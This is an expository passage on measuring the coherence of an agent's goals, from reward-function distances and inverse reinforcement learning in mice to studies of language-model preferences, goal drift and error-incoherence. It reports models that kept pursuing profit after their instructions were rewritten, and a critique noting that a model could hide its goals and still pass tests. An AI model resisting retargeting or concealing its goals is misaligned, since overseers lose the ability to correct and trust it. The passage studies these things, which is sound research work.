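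The steps are simplest for a single choice. Suppose an experimenter estimates on four occasions how much a mouse values three outcomes. Adding the same number to all the values, or doubling them all, would not change what the mouse prefers. We can therefore canonicalise by subtracting the value of getting nothing from each value, and normalise by dividing the results by the square root of the sum of their squares.

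| Occasion | Estimated values (nothing, carrot, cheese) | Canonicalised | Normalised | Distance from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 5 | 0, 2, 4 | 0, 0.45, 0.89 | 0 |
| B | 0, 10, 20 | 0, 10, 20 | 0, 0.45, 0.89 | 0 |
| C | 0, 4, 2 | 0, 4, 2 | 0, 0.89, 0.45 | 0.63 |
| D | 5, 3, 1 | 0, −2, −4 | 0, −0.45, −0.89 | 2 |

A and B describe the same goal, C swaps carrot and cheese, and D reverses the whole order. Without the first two steps, B would be 16.6 from A and D only 5.7, so the identical goal would seem further away than the reversed one.

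The other distances depend on how we canonicalise. If we subtracted the average of the three values instead of the value of nothing, the distance between A and C would be 1 instead of 0.63, while the distance between A and B would still be zero. Skalse and colleagues prove that all the distances in their family agree about which reward functions are equivalent, and otherwise differ by no more than a constant factor. A distance of 0.63 therefore means little by itself, but we can compare it with other distances calculated in the same way.

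### Rewards over many steps

When an agent makes a series of moves, potential shaping can also disguise a goal, by adding bonuses that cancel out over time. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, remove it with a distance called EPIC. For a step from state *s* to state *s*′, the canonicalised reward is

*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *γm*(*s*′) − *m*(*s*) − *γM*

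where *m*(*s*) is the average reward for a step from *s* when the action and the next state are random, and *M* is the average of *m* over all states. Suppose shaping adds a bonus for every step that leaves a certain square. It raises both the reward for such a step and the average *m*(*s*) by the same amount, so subtracting *m*(*s*) cancels it. The term *γm*(*s*′) does the same for the square that the mouse enters.

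In the earlier two-square mouse example, with *γ* equal to 0.9, one estimate of the mouse's goal gives it a point for every step that ends in the right square, and another for every step that starts there.

| Step | Point for ending on the right | Canonicalised | Point for starting on the right | Canonicalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to left | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Left to right | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 |
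| Right to left | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.45 |
| Right to right | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 |

The original rewards are uncorrelated, but both give the mouse a reason to be in the right square, and the second simply pays one step later. After canonicalising, the rewards are perfectly correlated. EPIC turns the correlation *ρ* into a distance:

distance = √((1 − *ρ*) ÷ 2)

Here canonicalising reduces the distance from 0.71 to 0. The correlation ignores the units of reward, so it also takes care of normalising.

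### The same goal here or everywhere

A third estimate might give the mouse a point for every right turn. In its present home, right turns always lead to the right square. If we compare only the steps that are possible there, the distance between liking right turns and liking the right square is zero. If we also include steps from a home with the passages swapped, and give them equal weight, the correlation falls to zero and the distance rises to 0.71. An experimenter therefore has to choose which steps to include before using EPIC. Gleave and colleagues recommend a broad range of plausible ones.

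The distances in *STARC* apply to one environment at a time. They are zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in that environment in the same order, so for these two goals they would be zero in the mouse's present home and as large as possible in the one with swapped passages. But they predict better than EPIC how much an agent would lose in a given environment by pursuing one goal instead of the other. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation with this loss was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for a comparable STARC distance.

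EPIC with broad coverage is closer to the 2023 proposal, which is about how an agent would respond to changes in its world. But EPIC then requires estimates of the reward for steps that nobody has observed. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that these estimates are often inaccurate, because a reward function learnt from data is unreliable outside those data. The practical answer is to collect data in several environments before comparing reward functions.

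Ignoring units can also hide a real difference. Suppose a mouse will cross an electrified floor for cheese in the morning but not in the afternoon. If the reward functions cover only cheese, normalising removes any difference in how much the mouse values it, and the two goals look identical. If they also cover shocks, the value of cheese relative to a shock differs between morning and afternoon, and the distance between the goals is above zero. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses a stricter standard that treats doubling a reward as a real change. Two rewards are equivalent only if they lead to the same best policies in every task, including tasks that add other rewards.

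### How large a distance matters

Even if a mouse has the same goal at two decisions, estimation errors will make the inferred goals differ. Skalse and colleagues tested their method for measuring the distance between reward functions on a simulated arm that reaches for a target. The true distance between the original reward function and a shaped version of it was zero, but their estimate from samples was 0.90. The estimate for the opposite of the original was 1.71. The method ranked the goals in the right order, but someone who saw only the 0.90 would have thought two equivalent goals were far apart.

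The choice of inference method adds further error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) applied two methods to the same people's choices, and the inferred rewards had an average correlation of about 0.75 in a pedestrian task and 0.86 in a highway driving task. EPIC's formula would convert a correlation of 0.75 to a distance of 0.35. Some of this disagreement may be harmless, because the study compared the original rewards rather than canonicalised ones, but canonicalising removes only differences due to shaping. When *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) added increasing random noise to a shaped reward function, distances that canonicalise eventually did no better than one that doesn't.

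An experimenter can estimate how much of the distance between two inferred goals is due to error by splitting the data from each decision in half and inferring a goal from each half. If the morning and afternoon goals are no further apart than the two goals inferred from the morning alone, the experimenter has no reason to think that the mouse's goal changed.

### One goal or a separate goal for each choice

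Instead of measuring the distance between two goals, we can ask how much worse we would predict an agent's behaviour if we had to use the same goal for every decision. The following score is an illustration built from MEG, not a published measure:

coherence = MEG for the best shared goal ÷ sum of the MEG scores for the best separate goals

Suppose the mouse sees the cheese before each of its two choices, and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. We consider only goals about whether the mouse gets cheese, and under the shared goal the mouse has to value cheese in the same way both times.

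| Goes to the cheese in the morning | Goes to the cheese in the afternoon | Shared goal | Separate goals | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.39 | 0.39 | 1 |
| 80% | 20% | 0 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 80% | 60% | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.77 |

In the first row, the goal of getting cheese predicts both choices as well as separate goals do. In the second, the mouse seeks cheese in the morning and avoids it in the afternoon, so a shared goal does no better than chance. The separate scores cannot add up to less than the shared one, because both separate goals could be the same as the shared goal. The ratio therefore lies between 0 and 1 unless the mouse moves at random both times. In that case, both scores are zero and the ratio is undefined, which is reasonable because there are no goals to compare.

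The third row is a problem because the mouse seems to want cheese both times, yet its coherence is only 0.77. It seems to be worse at getting the cheese in the afternoon, perhaps because it is tired. The coherence is low because MEG uses one value of *β*, which describes how reliably an agent picks better actions, for all the agent's decisions. The best single value predicts that the mouse will go to the cheese 70% of the time on both occasions, which is wrong each time.

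We can fix this by letting *β* vary between choices, as long as it has the same sign for both. The shared goal then predicts 80% in the morning and 60% in the afternoon, and the coherence returns to 1. If the signs could differ, a mouse that avoids cheese in the afternoon would count as one that wants cheese but reliably picks the worse action.

However, this correction can hide real differences between goals. For the mouse in the second row, the shared goal can predict the morning choice perfectly and treat the afternoon choice as random, which raises the coherence from 0 to 0.5. The effect is stronger when the contrary tendency is weak. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time in the morning and 40% in the afternoon, its coherence is 0.19 with a single *β* but 0.91 with two.

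It is therefore better to report how well the shared goal accounts for each choice, as well as the overall ratio. For this last mouse, the shared goal accounts for all of the morning's score of 0.19 and none of the afternoon's 0.02. To confirm a tendency as weak as the afternoon's, the experimenter would need many more observations: about 150 choices for the evidence to favour a 40% or 60% tendency over chance by 20 to 1, compared with about 16 for an 80% tendency.

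### Goals that mention particular choices

The mouse that seeks cheese in the morning and avoids it in the afternoon does maximise one utility function:

*U* = cheese in the morning − cheese in the afternoon

If we allow this as a shared goal, it predicts both choices as well as the separate goals do, so the coherence is 1. We can do the same for any agent by adding up its separate goals and calling the result a single goal. The score is therefore informative only if we exclude goals that assign different values to the same outcome depending on which decision produced it.

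This rule requires us to describe the outcomes in common terms, which is easy for two pieces of cheese. For Mr Jones, we would have to describe how watering and mowing each affect both the grass and the neighbour, then check whether one set of values for those effects predicts both activities. If we described watering only by its effect on the grass and mowing only by its effect on the neighbour, we could not tell whether the two had the same goal.

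### How many goals to allow

Separate goals always fit the existing data at least as well as a shared goal, even when the difference between them is due to chance. One safeguard is to test the goals on choices that weren't used to fit them. Another is to penalise extra goals, as *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) does. It found that thirsty mice in a dark maze tended to head for the water first and later return to the entrance, and it named these two goals "thirsty" and "tired".

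In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) fit several reward functions to an agent and use a small neural network to estimate which one the agent is pursuing at each step. For ten thirsty mice in a maze with 127 positions, they settled on three goals: reaching the water, returning to the entrance and exploring. Goals beyond the fourth did little to improve the fit to data held back for testing. In recordings of people operating a robot arm, the fit to test data kept improving up to six goals, the most the researchers tried, but the goals beyond four covered only very short stretches, such as small adjustments of the gripper. The fit to test data therefore did not by itself give a sensible number of goals. In the maze, the network received each move before assigning it a goal, which may have made additional goals look more useful than they were.

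Better predictions don't always mean better estimates of the goals, either. Sheng and colleagues also simulated an agent that really had two goals. It started towards one corner of a grid, and each time it hit a barrier it became more likely to give up and head for the opposite corner. Their method, which uses two reward functions, predicted the agent's moves better than methods with one. But it was only moderately better at recovering how much the agent valued each square after giving up, with an average error of 5.6, against 6.7 for the best single-reward method. For the original goal, its error was slightly larger, at 2.4 against 2.1.

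A single goal can also predict very varied behaviour. *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) modelled the routes of ships in the Arctic, which differ widely between vessels. Once the shared reward function was flexible enough to capture the effects of the route and the surroundings, adding information specific to each vessel did not improve predictions. The study compared ships rather than one agent's decisions, but an experimenter should likewise check whether a more flexible shared goal would explain an agent's behaviour before inferring that its goals differ between decisions.

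### When one goal looks like several

The robot recordings show how an agent with one goal can seem to have several. Sheng and colleagues found separate reward functions for approaching an object, grasping it, carrying it and making minor adjustments. A person moving a cup to a shelf does all of these to get the cup onto the shelf. A reward function fitted to only one stage will describe that stage's subgoal, so comparing the stages would suggest low coherence. To check whether the operator has one goal or several, an experimenter could move the shelf closer, so that the operator can push the cup into place without grasping it. Someone who only wants the cup on the shelf should then be willing to skip the grasp.

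The maze case is less clear. Mice could drink at most once every 90 seconds, and the model's states recorded only a mouse's position in the maze, not its thirst. A single goal of staying hydrated and safe might explain why a mouse runs to the water when thirsty and leaves after drinking. But a mouse with that goal would move differently from the same position depending on its thirst, and a reward function based on position alone cannot predict both moves.

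Differences in information can have an even stronger effect. Suppose the mouse finds cheese by smell, and a fan in the afternoon makes the smell seem to come from the wrong side. The mouse might go to the cheese 80% of the time in the morning and 20% in the afternoon, and score 0 for coherence although it wants cheese both times. If we model the mouse as observing the smell instead of the cheese, and as believing that the cheese is where the smell seems to come from, the same goal predicts both choices and the mouse's coherence is 1.

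*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) gives a mathematical example of the same mistake. An expert knows a fact that determines where its actions lead, but the observer doesn't. The observer averages over the possibilities and assumes the expert most values the states it visits most often. The observer therefore ranks two states the wrong way round if the expert reaches the better one no more than half the time, which can happen when the fact often makes the other state the sensible choice. An observer who also infers what the expert knew can avoid this mistake.

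The available options can also differ between decisions. In the morning, a mouse might choose between cheese and a carrot, and in the afternoon between a carrot and nothing. If it picks the cheese and then the carrot, both choices fit a single ranking of cheese over carrot over nothing. But an experimenter who assigned 1 to whatever the mouse picked and 0 to everything else would infer two goals 1.41 apart, as though they had nothing in common. It is safer to compare only outcomes that were available both times, or to check whether one set of values could explain both choices.

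### When several goals look like one

The opposite mistake happens when different goals lead to the same action. Gleave and colleagues imagine an agent that can reach three states, A, B and C. A user prefers them in that order, but the agent has learnt to prefer A, then C, then B. It goes to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least favourite. The goals behind two of an agent's decisions could differ in the same way, and no one would notice while A was available.

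They also compare two reward functions on a small grid with a cliff. When every move goes as intended, the same route is best under both. When there is a serious risk of slipping, the best route under one of them changes to one that incurs a small penalty but stays away from the cliff. The EPIC distance between the two reward functions is 0.27, although an observer who watched only the safe version of the grid would see no difference in behaviour.

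The distance between two reward functions can also be misleadingly small if the comparison leaves out the states where they differ. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function that matched the true one almost everywhere but gave a larger reward near a "mirage" on the far side of a wall. The distance between the two functions was 0.017 when measured on the moves of a random agent, which rarely got that far, and 0.00005 on the moves of an expert, which went straight to the real goal. A mixture of both agents' moves covered more of the maze and gave a distance of 0.40. Agents trained on the false reward function performed far worse than those trained on the true one.

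The ratio of shared to separate scores has the same weakness. Suppose the cheese is always on the right. In the morning the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, and in the afternoon it goes right 80% of the time. A shared goal predicts both choices equally well, so the coherence is 1. If the experimenter puts the cheese on a random side and allows goals about both cheese and position, the best shared goal predicts the mouse's moves only when the cheese is on the right. When the cheese is on the left, the two tendencies conflict and the shared goal does no better than chance, so the coherence falls to 0.5.

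*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates this kind of ambiguity, which an experimenter can reduce by watching the agent in several environments, from the harmless kind that comes from rescaling a reward function. To measure coherence, the experimenter has to vary the environment at every decision, because identifying the agent's goal at one decision gives no evidence about its goal at an untested one.

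### Goals that change when the agent learns something

Suppose Mr Jones waters his lawn in June, reads in July that watering is draining the local river, and lets the grass go brown in August. If the reward functions inferred from June and August cover only the grass, they will differ. If they also cover the river, the same goal may explain both months: he wants green grass, but not if watering it drains the river, and only his beliefs about the effect of watering have changed.

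But we could explain any change this way. The mouse that avoids cheese in the afternoon might want cheese until it has seen the afternoon's maze. This goal refers to something the mouse has learnt, but only as a way of picking out a particular choice. An experimenter can test whether a goal depends on the information or on the particular choice by changing when the agent gets the information. For example, if an agent will make two choices about watering, the experimenter could tell it about the river before the first choice, between the two, or not at all.

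| When it learns about the river | Goal depends on the river | Goal depends on which choice it is |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first choice | Doesn't water, doesn't water | Waters, doesn't water |
| Between the choices | Waters, doesn't water | Waters, doesn't water |
| Never | Waters, waters | Waters, doesn't water |

Ordinary observation covers only the middle row, where both agents behave alike. The first agent applies one goal to new facts as they arrive, like the robot that fetches or avoids cheese as it is told, and it seems wrong to call it incoherent.

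A mouse that loses interest in cheese after eating some is a similar case. Suppose it goes to the cheese on 80% of mornings. If it wants one piece a day, it should look for cheese in the afternoon only on the 20% of days when it ate none that morning. If its goal is instead to avoid cheese every afternoon, it should do so whether or not it has eaten.

Changing the timing does not settle every case. Suppose Mr Jones comes to prefer wildflower meadows after spending a summer near one. If he had spent the previous summer there, he would have stopped watering earlier, so his behaviour follows the first column of the table. Yet he seems to have acquired a new goal instead of learning a fact relevant to an old one. The experimenter could then try to reverse the change by correcting the information. If Mr Jones stopped watering because of the report about the river, he should start again when he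 learns that it was wrong, but no such correction would undo a new taste for meadows.

Under the 2023 proposal, the new taste lowers his coherence because he no longer wants the same thing from his garden. This isn't necessarily a fault, since the score doesn't measure whether he had good reasons to change. A low score does mean that his earlier choices are a poor guide to his later ones, which matters to someone who relies on him to keep the lawn green.

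## Experiments on whether language models keep the same goals

In their post proposing to measure coherence by comparing goals, MacDermott and colleagues write that "more intelligence doesn't necessarily bring more coherence". Many arguments about AI risk assume instead that a highly intelligent system would pursue one goal consistently. The background to the remark is an essay in which the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the "hot mess" theory, that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, and tested it with a small survey.

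Four volunteers together listed 60 entities: machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five volunteers then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. All had research experience in neuroscience or machine learning, and none knew the hypothesis. Among living creatures, institutions and machine learning models alike, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower for coherence. The volunteers also judged machine learning models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

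These are opinions about behaviour, and the volunteers agreed much less about coherence than about intelligence. One reason may be that the question combined several things, including how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. Sohl-Dickstein adds that clever animals may only seem incoherent because people understand fewer of their actions. A crow, for example, may be as coherent as a sea anemone. A less coherent entity can also have a larger effect on the world. If one entity has 10 units of capability and applies 80% of them to its goal, it applies 8 units, while an entity that applies only 30% of 100 units applies 30.

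Later researchers tested language models directly, but they used "coherence" to mean different things. Some asked whether one utility function fits many choices, some whether an agent keeps the same goal over time, and some whether a model gives the same answer when asked again.

### One utility function for many choices

The first tests of this kind borrowed from economics. In 2023, researchers gave GPT models small budgeting tasks like those in revealed preference experiments. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, cite this work as evidence that language models can choose rationally in narrow settings, and set out to test a much wider range of choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders, then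 fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) ÷ √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

Here *μ* is an outcome's average utility, *σ*² is the variance of its utility, and Φ converts the result to a probability using the normal distribution. Suppose outcomes A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of 1. The formula predicts that the model will choose A over B 76% of the time, B over C also 76%, and A over C 92%.

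The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Preference cycles were also rarer in larger models. A model choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. In another test, the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models as the models get larger.

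### Wording and order

The fitted utilities also give exchange rates between outcomes. According to Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. This rate depends heavily on the wording. Mazeika and colleagues originally asked which of two states of the world the model prefers, for example one in which some Americans are saved from a terminal illness or one in which some Japanese people are, without saying that the others die. A model could therefore treat the options as two pieces of news. News that someone has recovered from malaria is good, but if that person is in the United States rather than Nigeria, it also reveals an unusual case of malaria there.

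A reader reran the experiment on GPT-4o and got about 6.2 American lives per Japanese life with the original wording, but about 1.7 when each option also stated that the other people would die. The paper's first author replied that the question was meant to be about news, so the two wordings describe different states of the world and may reasonably get different answers. This is a fair reply, but it means the original figure is a poor measure of how much the model values a life. The first author also agreed that a model does not have a single utility function, because its exchange rates move much closer to 1 when it reasons before answering.

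The order of the options also matters, since models often favour the option in a particular position. Averaging over both orders treats a model that always answers "A" as indifferent. The first author defends this by arguing that a person forced to choose without a preference might also always pick the first option.

Neither wording nor order explains all the inconsistency. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven models with publicly downloadable weights to compare 50 items in each of four categories: which joke was funnier, which city had more people, which isotope had the longer half-life, and which person a driverless car should sacrifice. They used four wordings and presented each pair in both orders. They then tested a rule that holds whenever choices come from one ranking plus the same kind of random noise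 for every item. If a model chooses A over B and B over C, each at least half the time, it should choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices.

In nearly all cases, the models broke this rule significantly more than noise would explain, even when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time. For example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

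*Utility Engineering* allows the noise to differ between outcomes, so the rule is slightly too strict as a test of its model. Suppose A and B have averages of 2 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while C has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. The formula then gives a 92% chance of choosing A over B but only a 74% chance of choosing A over C, which breaks the rule without creating a cycle. However, no set of averages and variances can produce a cycle of majority choices like the one in the athlete example.

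Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model switches between several rankings, each internally consistent. If it uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often, it will choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking. In the driverless car dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B appeared to use about 3.9 rankings and Gemma 4 31B one. For jokes, Gemma 4 31B appeared to use about three.

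A model may appear to use several rankings without having several sets of values. OLMo 3 7B appeared to use almost five rankings when comparing the populations of cities. These comparisons have correct answers, so its choices more likely reflect patchy knowledge than conflicting goals. In tests on simulated data, the method was also less reliable at recovering five rankings than smaller numbers of them.

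### Making an option better

A utility function that fits a fixed list of choices may still fail to predict new ones. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this by taking outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and writing stronger and weaker versions of each. For example, if a model prefers a small increase in religious freedom over a new park, it should also prefer a large increase over the park. The study built 100 "ladders" of seven versions each and had models choose between every version and each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. A model passes for a given ladder and alternative if the rate at which it chooses the ladder's outcome never falls as the outcome gets better.

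On average, the 16 model configurations passed 59.5% of the time. Six of the models took the test both with and without reasoning before they answered.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

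Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models considerably, but GLM-4.5 did worse with it. Size had no clear effect. The middle-sized GPT-5.4 model did best of the three, and Ministral 3B, which is far smaller, did about as well as the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

When the models directly compared two versions from the same ladder, they chose the better one about 97% of the time. Random error alone does not explain their failures well, because pass rates varied widely by subject. With reasoning, models passed 89% of the time on questions about life and species but only 39% on personal freedom.

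The pass rate has two weaknesses as a measure of coherence. First, a model fails if it chooses any of the seven versions even slightly less often than the one before. GLM-4.5 without the later stages of training passed only 10.1% of the time, although a steadily rising curve fitted its choices almost perfectly. Second, a model can pass without responding to the improvements at all, by choosing every version equally often. This may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, whose average choices hardly changed from one version to the next. Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote the ladders, which could have given it a further advantage.

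### The same preferences in another setting

A model may have consistent preferences in a questionnaire but different ones while doing a job. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) compared five models in five settings: a plain question, a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script. In each setting, the model reasoned briefly about the task and then chose between two options. Across more than 1.2 million choices, changing the setting affected what the models chose much more than rewording the question or changing how randomly they picked their words did.

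In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six questions, such as which had "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. The researchers compared every pair of settings for every model and question, and found a significant difference in 37% of cases. The number of differences ranged from 15 of 60 cases for Llama 3.1 8B to 33 of 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. All five models leaned more towards poorer countries when writing a video script than they did on average, and more towards richer ones when answering the plain question.

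The other experiment covered 50 outcomes. The broad order of the categories stayed much the same, but exchange rates between outcomes changed by a median factor of 2.47. If a model treated one outcome as worth two of another in the first setting, a change of this size would make it worth about five, or less than one, in the second.

This is close to the 2023 proposal, because the researchers infer preferences separately in each setting and then compare them. But a choice made while writing a Reddit post may reflect the model's prediction of what such a post would say, rather than the model's own goals. A novelist who writes a greedy character and then a generous one has not changed their own goals. To test whether the model's goals differ between settings, an experimenter would need to give its choices the same consequences in each one, for example by having every choice direct a budget to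 one cause or another.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether stated preferences motivate language models. They asked models to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and technical incident reports. In return for good work, they offered outcomes the models had said they valued. A panel of other language models judged the work without knowing what the writer had been offered. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent stated preferences are not evidence that those preferences affect behaviour elsewhere. This seems right as a warning, but the experiment would also miss a real preference if the models were already doing their best or did not believe the offer.

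### Keeping a goal over time

Everitt and colleagues' block-stacking tasks measured how much of its ability a model uses to pursue a goal, while goal-drift experiments test whether it keeps pursuing that goal at all. In *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), a language model manages a simulated investment fund. Its instructions are either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in, and no stock serves both goals. Each step represents one quarter of a year. The model also receives news articles and emails that favour the other goal, though none contains a direct instruction to switch.

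The drift score compares the model's investments with those it makes when there is no such pressure:

drift = share of budget invested for the goal without pressure − share invested for the goal under pressure

If the model puts 80% of its budget into suitable stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.2. If the share rises under pressure, the drift counts as zero rather than negative.

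With simple instructions, the four models tested had drift scores of 0.51 to 0.93 when their goal was profit, and 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Drift fell to almost nothing when the instructions added that the assigned goal was their "one and only goal" and that they should ignore the other. Some of the drift under the simple instructions may therefore have come from a reasonable reading of vague wording, since a human fund manager would also take emails from investors into account.

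In a harder version, the model had to pursue profit temporarily as a means to its goal of cutting emissions, then return to that goal. After the switch back, Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks in all 240 runs, even when it had pursued profit for 64 quarters. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. The models were generally worse at selling the stocks they had bought earlier than at buying new ones that suited their goal.

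Buying and selling stocks are different decision nodes. A model's purchases may fit the goal of low emissions, while the stocks it doesn't sell fit the goal of profit. But keeping a stock requires no action, so the model may have overlooked those stocks. An experimenter could test this by having the simulation sell every stock each quarter unless the model chose to keep it. If the model then chose to keep the polluting stocks, that would be stronger evidence that the two decisions had different goals.

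Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the early part of a run with meaningless filler of the same length, most models drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced the model's own earlier messages with random text, drift increased with the number of messages replaced. They take this as suggestive evidence that models copy patterns from earlier in the conversation. However, a model that copies random text cannot use the trading tools, so it gets a high drift score whether or not its goal has changed.

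In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the same simulation with newer models. Given the clearer kind of instructions, models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed practically no drift over 30 quarters. The researchers then had these models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that doesn't reason before acting continued to depart from the assigned goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it. In a second simulation, where models decided which hospital patients to treat first, the effect of taking over another model's run depended strongly on the setting.

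In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 quarters before the researchers rewrote its original instructions to ask for low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. A version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasoned first usually switched. The models almost always followed one goal or the other completely.

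Drift scores count the models that carried on with their earlier goal as failures, because they measure whether an agent follows the goal it has been given. That may be what its users care about most. But a model that pursues profit in all 25 quarters has the same goal at every decision node, so it is perfectly coherent under the 2023 proposal. In the terms of MacDermott and colleagues, these models had coherence but lacked retargetability, the ability to take on a new goal when someone changes what the agent should value.

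### The same answer on repetition

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, took up Sohl-Dickstein's theory by studying models' mistakes. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the error into a consistent part, called bias, and a random part, called variance:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Error-incoherence is 0 for a model that makes the same mistake every time and 1 for a model whose mistakes average out to the right answer.

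The score can give surprising results. Suppose a coding task has one test, which a program either passes (1) or fails (0), and error is the average squared distance from a pass.

| How often the model passes | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.8 |

With a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so a model that gets better at the task scores as more incoherent. With several tests, the score also depends on how the failures are spread across them. A model that always passes one test and always fails another scores 0, while a model that passes each test half the time scores 0.5.

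The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence was higher on questions that led to longer reasoning or more actions. These questions were also harder, so the researchers compared repeated attempts at the same question. On both the science questions and the coding tasks, the longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence, meaning that the models' failures were less predictable. Longer and shorter attempts were about equally successful on average, so a difference in pass rates cannot explain this result.

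When the researchers allowed models more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Claude Sonnet 4. Thinking for longer therefore does not necessarily make a model less coherent, and a long attempt may instead be a sign that the model has got into difficulty. Averaging several answers also reduced error-incoherence. With o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, while bias stayed the same.

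Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general knowledge questions at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of various sizes to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks got closer to that point, but bias fell much faster than variance as size increased. They interpret this as learning the right objective faster than learning to pursue it reliably over many steps.

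Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper concludes that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. A critique, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, argues that the paper's measure of incoherence, which compares variance with bias, cannot support this. A model with almost no error of either kind could have a thousand times more variance than bias and so score as highly incoherent, yet still pursue a harmful goal. A rock, which always does the same thing, would score as very coherent. The critique adds that the paper largely assumes models do not hide their goals. A model that hid its goals could answer every test question correctly, leaving no consistent error to find.

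Consistent errors are also weak evidence of a wrong goal. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question probably has a false belief about chemistry. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* calls its measure "incoherence". The full paper calls it "error-incoherence", which is a better description because the measure concerns only the make-up of a model's mistakes.

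### Whether larger models are more coherent

These studies seem to disagree about scale, partly because they measure different things.

| Study | What counts as coherence | Larger, newer or more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Sohl-Dickstein | People's overall impression of consistent goals | Less coherent |
| Mazeika and colleagues | One utility function fits many choices | More coherent |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Improving an option never makes it less popular | No clear trend |
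| Trhlik and colleagues | Preferences stay the same in different writing tasks | Most capable model least consistent |
| Menon and colleagues | The agent keeps its assigned goal over time | Less drift, except in some runs begun by another model |
| Hägele and colleagues | Errors are the same on repetition | More consistent on easy questions, less on the hardest |

Most of these results could be true of a single model. It might rank hundreds of outcomes with few cycles in its preferences, run a fund for years without drifting from its instructions, and still make a different mistake each time it fails a hard physics problem. It would count as coherent by both Mazeika et al.'s and Menon et al.'s measures, but its error-incoherence would be high. A larger version could have less drift and less total error, but a greater share of the remaining error could be random.

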